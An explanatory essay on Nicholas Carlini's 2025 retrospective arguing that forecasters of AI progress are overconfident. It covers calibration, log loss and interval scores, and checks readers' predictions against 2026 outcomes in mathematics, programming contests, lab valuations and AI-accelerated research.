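# Nicholas Carlini's 2025 retrospective on AI forecasts and overconfidence

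## What did Nicholas Carlini ask his readers to forecast?

In November 2024, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to forecast where AI would stand in 2027 and 2030, using a questionnaire of about 30 questions. His early 2025 blog post, *AI forecasting retrospective: you're (probably) over-confident*, examines how the answers were spread and argues that at most half of his readers could turn out to be right. He did not grade the forecasts, since nobody could yet know the outcomes.

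Carlini's job is to attack machine-learning systems. On his home page, he describes buying expired web domains that popular image datasets still pointed to, which gave him control over 0.01% of each dataset and so a way to poison the models trained on it. He joined Google Brain after finishing his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and stayed when Brain merged into Google DeepMind. In March 2025, he announced in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he was leaving to spend a year at the AI company Anthropic.

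The retrospective is part 2.5 of a series on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Carlini planned the series in three parts and then kept adding to it. In part 1, *How I Use "AI"*, he described how he used language models in his own work and estimated that they made him at least 50% faster at writing code. It was out by 4 August 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison (2024) linked to it in his blog entry *4th August 2024*. Part 2 was the questionnaire, dated 25 November 2024. In part 2.75, *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), published on 13 March 2025, Carlini gave his own view that everyone, himself included, should hold very wide error bars. He left his worries about AI for part 3.

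People filled in the questionnaire before Carlini had set out his own expectations at length, so they had no detailed forecast of his to copy. But he opened the questionnaire with his opinion that most people are too sure of themselves.

### The 2024 quiz

Two complaints about how people discuss AI led Carlini to write the questionnaire ("the 2024 quiz" from here on). In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) wrote that many of the people he talked to held very confident opinions about the future of AI, but that if he had asked them five years earlier, they would have been just as confident and completely wrong. He offered no data for this impression, which is hard to check because few people write down what they expect and fewer look back at what they wrote.

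His other complaint was vagueness. No particular event would force someone to retract the claim that AIs can never reason. The claim that an AI system will never beat a human at Go is specific enough to be proved wrong, as it was by 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Carlini made the same complaint about enthusiasts, who can safely say at any time that "AIs will be as smart as PhDs." An examiner could check the more specific claim that an AI system will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

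Carlini asked his readers for predictions that an observable event could prove wrong, each with a stated degree of confidence. Writing that confidence down as a number in advance keeps forecasters who turn out to be wrong from falsely claiming that they were only guessing, and it lets those who really were guessing show it.

About half of the questions were yes/no, and readers gave the probability that the event would happen. The other half concerned quantities, and readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true value. As an invented example of the first type, a reader might give a 35% chance that an AI system will pass the Berkeley exam by 2027. As an invented example of the second, the reader might estimate that the best system in 2027 will solve between 30% and 80% of the problems on some hard mathematics test.

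Carlini also defined "AI system" broadly. The system could do anything as long as it received no human input, so a language model could search the internet, use a calculator, or write and run programs. Forecasts depend on this definition, because a reader who pictured a model doing long multiplication without a calculator would be answering a different question.

Readers could answer any number of questions. Answers were anonymous by default, but readers could attach a name and commentary and share a permanent link. Carlini would email those who left an address only once a year, each January from 2026 to 2030, to remind them of their predictions and tell them how accurate they had been so far. He also asked permission to quote people's explanations anonymously in a follow-up post.

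This design is good for teaching people about their own judgment, which was its main purpose, but it is weaker as a survey. The respondents were people who read a security researcher's blog and enjoy this sort of exercise, and because they could skip questions, different groups may have answered different questions. What the answers show about overconfidence therefore applies primarily to these volunteers.

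### Calibration and 90% intervals

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Events they call 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. If events they call 95% certain happen only 75% of the time, they are overconfident.

Carlini's ranges work the same way. A 90% interval is a range given with 90% confidence, and a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value about nine times in ten. A calibrated forecaster who gives 15 such intervals, roughly the number of range questions in the 2024 quiz, should therefore expect one or two to miss. Overconfident forecasters make their intervals too narrow, while someone who never misses over a long run has made them too wide.

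One person's score is a noisy measure of their calibration, however. Even if the 15 questions were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated reader would miss four or more about 6% of the time by chance. But questions about AI progress are related. A reader who underestimates how fast the whole field will move will probably forecast too low on several of them, so a bad score may reflect one mistaken belief about speed rather than several separate errors.

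Calibration is also a different thing from knowledge. On a list of yes/no questions where half the answers are yes, a person who writes 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has told us nothing. To reward knowledge and calibration together, forecasters use a scoring rule, and the one Carlini had used in an earlier game is log loss. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

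loss = −ln(*p*)

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who assigned 100% probability to the correct outcome scores zero, and the score grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

| Probability given to what happened | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 10% | 2.303 |
| 1% | 4.605 |
| 0.1% | 6.908 |

In the table, raising a forecast from 90% to 99.9% reduces the penalty by about a tenth of a point if the event happens, but increases it by 4.6 points if it doesn't.

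Because of that asymmetry, forecasters do best when they report what they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, their expected loss is −*q* ln(*p*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero shows that this loss is lowest at *p* = *q*, so overstating or understating one's confidence raises it.

### The GPT-4 quiz

Carlini had already run a forecasting game in August 2023. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), players saw a series of questions and entered a number between 0 and 1 for how likely GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, was to answer each one correctly. The first question was about the capital of France, and the instructions included the warning "But don't be over-confident!" All the questions concerned GPT-4 as it was at launch, so the outcomes were already known and Carlini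 could score players as soon as they finished.

His motive was much the same as in 2024. He had the impression that most people who made confident claims about the abilities and limits of language models did not know what current models could do. At the end, each player saw their average log loss, a comparison with other players, and an estimate of how much their score would have improved with better calibration. Carlini pointed out there that anyone can get 0.69 without knowing anything, by leaving every answer at 50%.

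Carlini lists other players' average scores for 28 questions, and 26 of them are worse than the know-nothing score of 0.69. The mean of these averages is 1.40, about twice the know-nothing score. The two exceptions are the questions on the capital of France (0.118) and integration by parts (0.558). The worst average is 2.394, for a task labelled "ASCII hello". Finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe also has a poor average, at 2.219.

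The players may have known a fair amount about GPT-4 despite their poor average score, because a few very confident mistakes can dominate a log-loss average. One wrong answer given at 99.9% confidence adds 6.9 to the total loss, as much as ten answers left at 50%. If a player is 99.9% sure on all 28 questions and right on 25 of them (89%), the correct answers add almost nothing and the three wrong ones add 20.7. The average is then 0.74, which is worse than the 0.69 scored by someone who leaves every answer at the default 50%. With the same answers at 90% confidence, the player would have averaged 0.34.

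The same arithmetic applies across players. If one player in nine was 99.9% sure of the wrong answer to a question and the other eight all said 50%, the average loss on that question would be about 1.38, close to the mean of 1.40 that Carlini's figures give. That mean could therefore come from moderate overconfidence in most players or extreme overconfidence in a minority.

The average loss does show that the group as a whole was overconfident on these questions. A calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of *p* should expect a loss of −*p* ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.693, its value at 50%. Calibrated players might have scored above 0.69 on some questions by bad luck, but they should not have averaged 1.40 over all 28. Answering 50% to every question would have halved the group's loss.

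It is less clear how far this applies beyond the game. Carlini was looking for questions that reveal "surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4", as he wrote when inviting players to submit more, and a test that favours surprises will make almost anyone look overconfident. A player whose 90% answers are reliable on everyday tasks could do badly on questions chosen partly because intuition fails on them. All the players also faced the same model and the same 28 outcomes, so having many players does not make up for having few questions.

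The game was also about a model that already existed, and players gave only probabilities. Half of the 2024 quiz called for ranges, and all of it was about systems that nobody had built yet. People who were wrong about what GPT-4 could do had failed to keep up with the present and might have corrected this by using the model for an afternoon, but they could not check a forecast about AI in 2030 that way. Carlini also had no answer key for the quiz when he wrote the retrospective, so he could not compute anyone's log loss or count how many ranges contained the true value.

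## How could he call the forecasts overconfident before any outcome was known?

Carlini compared the forecasts with each other, since the outcomes were not yet known. His main example in the retrospective is a question about what share of contestants an AI would beat in programming contests. No single value lay inside more than half of the readers' 90% intervals, so at most half of the intervals can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be. If the readers were well calibrated, about 90% of the intervals should be expected to contain it. Readers could also have guaranteed that their interval was right by entering 0% to 100%, because the answer had to lie in that range.

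### Counting the overlaps

Suppose ten readers answer the contest question with these ranges: 0–100, 10–40, 20–50, 30–60, 50–80, 70–90, 80–95, 85–99, 90–100 and 95–100. We can count how many ranges contain each possible answer.

| If the answer is | Ranges that contain it | Readers who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0–100, 10–40, 20–50, 30–60 | 4 |
| 65 | 0–100, 50–80 | 2 |
| 90 | 0–100, 70–90, 80–95, 85–99, 90–100 | 5 |
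| 92 | 0–100, 80–95, 85–99, 90–100 | 4 |
| 95 | 0–100, 80–95, 85–99, 90–100, 95–100 | 5 |
| 99 | 0–100, 85–99, 90–100, 95–100 | 4 |

The largest overlap is five of the ten ranges, at 90 and 95, so at most 50% of the readers can be right. The real share could be much lower. A high overlap would not rule out overconfidence, because if all ten readers had answered 40–50, the overlap would be 100% and all ten might still be wrong.

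Being wrong once is different from being overconfident, since calibrated readers also miss one time in ten. To get from the overlap to overconfidence, take any probability distribution *P* for the answer. Call the *n* readers' ranges *I*₁ to *I*ₙ, write *c*(*y*) for the share of ranges that contain the value *y*, and let *M* be the largest overlap. Then

(1/*n*) × [*P*(*I*₁) + … + *P*(*I*ₙ)] = E[*c*(*Y*)] ≤ *M*

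The left side is the readers' average chance of a hit, which equals the expected share of readers who hit. That share is at most *M* whatever the outcome, so the average is also at most *M*. Let *f* be the fraction of readers whose ranges really have at least a 90% chance of containing the answer. These readers contribute at least 0.9*f* to the average, so if *M* is 50%, 0.9*f* ≤ 0.5 and *f* is at most 5/9. At least 4/9 of the readers are therefore overconfident on that question.

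We can get a stronger result because each reader gave an unbroken range. The median of *P* is the value that the outcome has at most a 50% chance of falling below and at most a 50% chance of falling above. A range that leaves out the median lies entirely on one side of it, so it has at most a 50% chance of being right. No value is inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of them leave out the median. At least half of the readers therefore stated 90% confidence in ranges that deserved 50% or less.

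This holds for every choice of *P*. A reader who is sure that AI progress will stall and a reader who is sure that it will accelerate sharply must both conclude that at least half of the group was badly overconfident, though they will disagree about who was. This result also just about justifies the "probably" in Carlini's title, at least on this question, since a reader picked at random has at least an even chance of having been overconfident. But it doesn't show that almost everyone was. In the invented example, if the answer is nearly certain to be 95, five of the ten readers were justified in putting 90% confidence in their ranges.

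### Could calibrated readers disagree this much?

The proof uses one distribution to judge all the readers, but they did not all know the same things. Someone who works at an AI company may have seen results that others had not, and each reader could be calibrated given what they knew.

Different information can explain a low overlap on one question, but not frequent low overlaps across many unrelated questions. If every reader is calibrated, on average 10% of them miss. Half or more can miss on at most one question in five, because a higher rate would push the average above 10%. This limit applies however the readers' information is related. Calibrated readers could therefore produce a largest overlap of 50% or less on up to a fifth of questions in the long run, or about three of the 15 or so range questions in the 2024 quiz. They could not keep exceeding that rate over many unrelated questions.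 Questions about AI progress are related, though, so a run of low overlaps would be weaker evidence of overconfidence here than the same run on 15 separate subjects.

A similar limit exists for yes/no questions. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, consider two experts who share a worldview, in the sense that each would reach the other's conclusion if they had the other's information. The mathematicians prove that the experts' probabilities for an event can differ by 1 − δ or more with a probability of at most

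2δ / (1 + δ)

for any δ between 0 and 1/2. For a gap of 90 percentage points, δ is 0.1 and the limit is about 18%.

A card game reaches this limit exactly. Someone draws one of 11 numbered cards, and two experts each give the probability that it is card 1 or card 2. The first expert learns only whether it is card 1, and the second learns only whether it is card 2. If it is card 1, the first expert says 100%. The second knows only that it is not card 2, which leaves ten cards, so they say 10%. If it is card 2, the roles reverse. The experts are therefore 90 points apart in two draws out of 11, though neither has made a mistake.

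A larger group of experts is more likely to include two who contradict each other. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, extended the limit to larger groups and found that it grows almost in proportion to the number of experts. So two readers who flatly contradict each other are weak evidence of overconfidence in a large crowd. Carlini's measure avoids this problem because it is the share of readers who can be right together, and the one-in-five limit on a low overlap is the same for ten readers as for a thousand.

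Readers may also have understood the question differently. If one pictured a cheap public chatbot and another pictured a company's best system running for days, their ranges could fail to overlap because they were forecasting different things. Carlini's broad definition of "AI system" reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A reader who noticed the ambiguity should have given a wider range, but one who missed it misread the question rather than overestimated their knowledge of AI.

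Timing could also explain some of the low overlap. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, a few weeks after the quiz appeared, and Carlini pooled answers from before and after the announcement. If half of the readers had answered in November with ranges below 80, and the other half in January with ranges above 80, the largest overlap could not exceed 50%, even if everyone within each group agreed. This would not fully excuse the November group, since a 90% range for a date years away has to leave room for news. But the low overlap would then have come from one surprise that moved everybody, and separating the answers by date would show whether that happened.

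### The missing numbers

The text of the retrospective gives neither the number of respondents nor a table of the largest overlap on each question. The proof holds for any number of readers, so the conclusion about those who answered doesn't depend on how many there were. But the number matters for generalizing beyond them, because a 50% overlap among 20 people could easily have been 65% with a different 20.

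The missing table is the more serious omission. Differences in information could explain the contest question's low overlap if it was the lowest of about 15 questions, but they could hardly explain similarly low overlap on most of them.

The respondents were volunteers, and letting them skip questions may also have distorted the result. Someone who knew nothing about programming contests might have skipped that question instead of entering a range of 0 to 100. Each such skip removed a wide range from the data and lowered the overlap, so the group may have looked more overconfident than it would have if everyone had answered every question.

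*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on experts' forecasts of AI's progress and effects, found that disagreement between the experts and each expert's own uncertainty each account for roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts. If every forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve of the same width, and the centres of those curves also follow a bell curve, an even split means that at most about 90% of the forecasters' ranges contain the same value, as calibration requires. For that share to fall to 50%, as it did among Carlini's readers, disagreement would have to make up about 86% of the variation. On this rough model, his readers disagreed with each other far more, relative to the doubt they expressed, than the experts did. The experts could still all be wrong in the same direction, and comparing their ranges would not reveal that.

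### Why 0 to 100 is a poor answer

Anyone could have guaranteed a hit by answering 0 to 100. That range gives no information about AI, but scoring by hit rate alone doesn't penalize it. A forecaster who answered 0 to 100 on nine questions and gave an absurd range that missed on the tenth would have a hit rate of exactly 90%.

Log loss, which Carlini used in the GPT-4 quiz, can't solve this, because a range does not say how likely each value inside it is. Forecasters can use the interval score instead. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, which research teams were submitting as ranges. For a 90% interval from *l* to *u*, the score is

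(*u* − *l*) + 20 × (distance from the true value to the nearest end, if it lies outside)

A lower score is better. The 20 comes from the confidence level. It is 2/α, where α is the 10% chance of a miss that the forecaster has accepted. Suppose the true share of contestants beaten is 99%.

| Range | Width | Charge for missing | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 85–100 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
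| 85–98 | 13 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 33 |
| 40–60 | 20 | 20 × 39 = 780 | 800 |

The range 85–98 misses but still scores much better than 0–100, because a near miss is more informative than a range that rules nothing out. The range 40–60 is nearly as narrow as 85–100, but its score is more than 50 times worse.

The score also rewards honesty, because forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the range they are 90% sure of. Raising the upper end of a range by one point adds one point to the penalty, but removes about 20 points if the answer lies above the range. A forecaster should therefore keep raising it until they see only a 5% chance that the answer is higher. The same reasoning leaves a 5% chance that the answer is below the range. On the contest question, 0–100 would be the best answer only for someone who saw at least a 5% chance that the AI would beat nobody and at least a 5% chance that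 it would beat everybody.

Carlini mentioned no penalty for wide ranges in his instructions for the 2024 quiz, so a cautious reader could have widened a range without being penalized.

### Why people give narrow ranges

Psychologists have seen the same behaviour in experiments since the 1960s. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) call it overprecision, to distinguish it from overestimating one's own performance and from wrongly thinking oneself better than others. They report that when people give 90% confidence intervals for facts such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half contain the right answer.

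Software developers, who may be closer to Carlini's readers than the students in many of these experiments, do no better. *How Good an Estimator Are You?*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, describes a ten-question quiz that Steve McConnell gives in his course on software estimation. For each question, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. On average they get 2.8 right, and only 2% of them get eight or more.

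Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, measured how much wider the ranges would have to be. They asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The intervals contained the truth 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median participant would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide, and even the best participant five times as wide. These factors depend on each person's worst errors, since reaching 95% means capturing 40 of the 42 answers. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found a smaller gap, with intervals that were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, a factor of 2.5.

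The confidence level people are asked for seems to have little influence on how wide a range they give. Yaniv and Foster told a separate group to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and those ranges were not significantly narrower than the 95% intervals. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found much the same in five experiments. Some of their participants were software developers estimating how long tasks would take. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the developers gave equally wide ranges whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. When Teigen and Jørgensen asked people how likely their own 90% intervals were to be right, the answer could be 50% or less.

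People may give narrow ranges because they are trying to be useful. In a study from *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster showed people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and told them that the correct number was 159. About 90% preferred 140–150, even though only the wider range contained the correct number. Someone who expects this reaction has good reason to give a narrow range. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and his co-author argue that psychologists are too quick to call narrow ranges irrational, because people normally give up some accuracy to make a guess more informative.

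Ranges may also be too narrow because of how people come up with them. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models judgment as drawing samples from memory or imagination, and attributes narrow intervals to samples that don't spread as widely as the possibilities themselves. This effect can be large. If someone imagines five outcomes, drawn independently from their beliefs, and reports the lowest and highest, the range covers on average only two thirds of the probability in those beliefs. They would need 19 outcomes to reach 90%.

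The format of the 2024 quiz may have increased overconfidence, because it asked for a low and a high number together. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) cites Soll and Klayman's finding that people are more overconfident when they give a single 80% range than when they give a lower and an upper limit separately, each with 90% confidence.

Most of this research used trivia questions, whose answers already existed, so its numbers may not carry over to forecasts about AI. But it suggests a more charitable reading of Carlini's result. If his readers gave ranges they would have trusted only about half the time, a largest overlap of 50% is unsurprising, and their mistake was to accept the label "90%". The forecasts would still mislead anyone who planned around them, but readers who mislabelled their ranges need a better question, while readers who believed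 in them need to be less sure of what they know. Carlini could have told the two groups apart by showing readers their finished ranges and asking how likely each was to be right. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* summarizes experiments in which people were far better calibrated when they judged a range in front of them than when they produced their own.

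## What did readers predict, and how do their answers look in December 2026?

A low overlap shows that many readers were wrong, but not which possibilities they overlooked. In his comments on individual questions, Carlini pointed out ranges that excluded plausible outcomes and pairs of answers that fit poorly together. The post's text doesn't give individual answers, so nobody can calculate hit rates from it, but some outcomes are now known.

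### Ranges that left out plausible outcomes

Some readers were 90% sure that the top AI lab would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, up from $86 billion earlier that year. The top of the readers' range is 1.7 times the bottom, so they allowed for less variation over several years than OpenAI's value had shown in a few months. Their range excluded the possibility that the top lab's value would fall, stay about the same or grow beyond $500 billion.

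Readers did not allow for the possibility that self-driving cars would make zero trips. Regulators can stop a service quickly, as California did in October 2023 when it suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. For trips to fall to zero, Waymo would also have had to stop. It was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week when the quiz appeared, although that rounds to zero as a share of all American car trips.

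Readers' ranges for AI's share of US electricity didn't go as low as 1%, although the most recent estimate at the time was close to that. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that servers with AI chips had used more than 40 terawatt-hours in 2023, about 1% of US consumption.

Carlini also thought readers had overestimated the cost of AI writing. In November 2024, OpenAI charged $0.60 per million output tokens for its small model, GPT-4o mini. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a million words cost about $0.80. A million words from the larger GPT-4o cost about $13.

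Looking up the current value would have helped with all four questions. A range that starts above today's value leaves only about a 5% chance that the quantity will stay the same or fall. That may be reasonable for a fast-growing quantity, but readers should know they are making that claim.

### Answers that fit poorly together

Carlini also noticed combinations of predictions that seemed odd, such as AI labs worth tens of trillions of dollars in a world without self-improving AI. These predictions don't have to be contradictory, because they may come from different readers. If 60% of readers expect enormous valuations and 60% doubt that AI will improve itself, only 20% have to believe both. If each prediction is held by at most 50% of readers, there may be nobody who believes both.

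For a single reader, the test is

*P*(A without B) ≥ *P*(A) − *P*(B)

Someone who gives a 30% chance to labs being worth tens of trillions of dollars and a 10% chance to self-improving AI must give at least a 20% chance to the first happening without the second. Even a reader whose range extends to $20 trillion may give only a 5% chance to anything higher, which is consistent with giving a 5% chance to self-improving AI.

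The valuation pair is still the hardest of Carlini's examples to reconcile. The whole US stock market was worth roughly $60 trillion when readers answered, so a lab worth tens of trillions would have to earn a large share of the whole economy's profits. AI able to do that would probably be good at AI research too. A reader's two answers could still be consistent if they expected a speculative bubble or laws against automated AI research.

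Another pair of predictions was that AI would cause billions of dollars in damage but would not help non-experts do serious harm. This pair is easier to defend, because experts can use AI to attack more targets and damage can also happen by accident. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion in July 2024, and an error in AI-written code could cause similar losses.

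The predictions in Carlini's third example, 10% unemployment and no household robot, are hardly in tension. Software could replace office workers long before a robot can tidy a kitchen. US unemployment also reached 10% in the early 1980s, in 2009 and in 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Unless the question required AI to be the cause, a reader could have been thinking of an ordinary recession.

### The yes/no questions

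One outcome can't prove a probability wrong unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%, so the yes/no questions test readers mainly by their average score over many answers. The correct answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded, as four of the subjects show.

The question about advertising is the simplest. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for users of the free version and the cheapest paid plan. The answer to a looser version of the question would have been yes even before the quiz appeared, because Microsoft was already showing ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023.

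Readers also predicted whether transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all leading language models since 2018, would stay dominant. This is becoming harder to judge because some newer models are hybrids. In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, in which three of every four layers replace the transformer's usual attention mechanism with one that needs less computation. Scoring the predictions would require a rule for whether such hybrids count as transformers. It would also require knowing which designs the leading companies use, which they often keep secret.

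The outcome for board games depends largely on Carlini's broad definition of an AI system, which would let a language model that plays chess badly install a chess engine and beat anyone. Only games without strong existing software would therefore be a real test.

Readers also forecast whether a government would start a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Six days before the quiz appeared, a US congressional commission had recommended one. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to build an AI platform for science, and in the order he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The answer is yes if that comparison is enough, but no if the government itself has to build the most powerful AI.

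### Eight questions before the first deadline

The quiz's "by 2027" could mean before 1 January 2027, which is less than a month away, or before the end of 2027, which is more than a year away. The first reading fits Carlini's reminder emails better, because the last is due in January 2030, too early to cover the rest of that year.

In this table, "settled" means that more time can't change the answer, and "leaning" refers to the earlier deadline.

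| Question | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures proved by AI | Several results in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis | Settled: more than zero |
| AI placing first in a programming contest | OpenAI's system outscored every team at a world final in 2025 | Settled: yes, if unofficial placings count |
| Value of the top lab | OpenAI passed $500 billion by February 2026 | Leaning above $500 billion |
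| Advertising in chatbots | Ads in ChatGPT since February 2026 | Settled: yes |
| US unemployment of 10% | 4.4% in December 2025 | Leaning no |
| Price of a million words | Well under $1 from cheap models | Leaning low |
| Household robot | On sale, with remote human help | Open |
| Self-improving AI | AI speeds up research but does not run it alone | Open |

Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in February 2026, excluding the money they were putting in. A reader who answered $300–500 billion was therefore too low, unless prices fall back before the deadline or the question concerned a different measure of value. In early November, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was about to go public in what could be the largest share offering ever. The answer also depends on whether Alphabet counts as a lab, since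 it owns Google DeepMind and was already worth about $2 trillion when readers answered.

The price of writing depends on the model. In December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.42 per million output tokens for its V3.2 model, or about $0.56 per million words. V3.2 is much more capable than GPT-4o, which had cost 24 times as much a year earlier. Many newer models also produce long hidden reasoning before they answer. Customers pay for those tokens too, so a million words of finished text can cost several times what a simple conversion from tokens to words suggests.

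The robot company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, with deliveries planned for 2026. For chores Neo couldn't do, the company offered to have an employee steer it remotely. A robot that needs this help would count in a question about what people can buy, but it would not meet Carlini's condition that an AI system receive no human input.

### Mathematics and programming contests

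Many readers thought AI was unlikely to prove any famous conjectures, and Carlini wrote that they were probably right. They had good reason to think so. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), researchers in 2024 chose problems with plenty of data and used AI to construct objects with measurable properties, such as arrangements of grid points in which no three form an isosceles triangle. Finding a good arrangement is very different from proving a general theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century.

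The answer still looked sound a year later. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, by the end of 2025 AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. It had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved some lesser-known open problems.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it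 the next day. Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of high-dimensional polyhedra.

People could disagree about the exact count under Carlini's definition. It rules out human input, and Alpöge guided much of Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis. The Hirsch result is a disproof, so an examiner might not count it as a conjecture proved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen the work. An examiner could dispute each case, but would have to reject all of them to get a count of zero, which would be perverse for a question about whether AI can settle famous problems.

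Being wrong here doesn't by itself make Carlini overconfident, because "probably" may mean only 60% or 70%. A reader who gave zero as both ends of a 90% interval made a much stronger claim. If the final count were three, that reader would receive a penalty of 60 points under the interval score, compared with 5 for someone who had answered 0–5.

Carlini did better on programming, where he thought an AI would probably place first in a contest by 2027. In September 2025, OpenAI entered a system at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, under the same five-hour limit as the students. It solved all 12 problems, while the best university team solved 11. The organizers ranked only the human teams, so its first place was unofficial. Two months earlier, an OpenAI system came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in a ten-hour contest in Tokyo that rewarded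 good approximate solutions rather than exact ones.

The two contests would also give different answers to the question of what share of contestants an AI would beat, on which Carlini found the low overlap. The share was 100% at the student finals, so even a range of 85–99% would have missed. It was a little lower in Tokyo.

Carlini got one of his contest and mathematics calls right and missed the other, where an outcome he thought unlikely happened. If he was 70% confident in both, his average log loss is 0.78, slightly worse than the 0.69 he would have scored by saying 50% twice. Any shared confidence above 50% would also have scored worse than 0.69, because the penalty for the miss outweighs the gain from the hit. Two calls are far too few to judge his forecasting.

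### AI's part in improving AI

Whether AI improves itself is the hardest of the eight questions to resolve, because people mean very different things by "improves itself." Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet." By that definition, the answer is no so far. If substantially speeding up the development of better AI is enough to count, the answer is probably yes.

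The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani report that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

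That estimate is very uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could instead be explained by a single jump with no other change of pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

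METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the explanation for the acceleration. According to Lorica, METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

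Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmarks also favour tasks a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have accelerated less.

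Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In a filing for its share offering, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

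Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also works out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and software improvements. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so if overall growth doubles while compute grows as before, software has to make up the whole difference:

new software growth ÷ old software growth = 2 + (compute growth ÷ old software growth)

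If compute used to contribute as much growth as software, software must now improve three times as fast. If compute contributed half as much, software must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't directly supply more of that. Cotra assumes labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Since they also use up the easier ideas sooner, she settles on about 10 times as fast, a very uncertain estimate.

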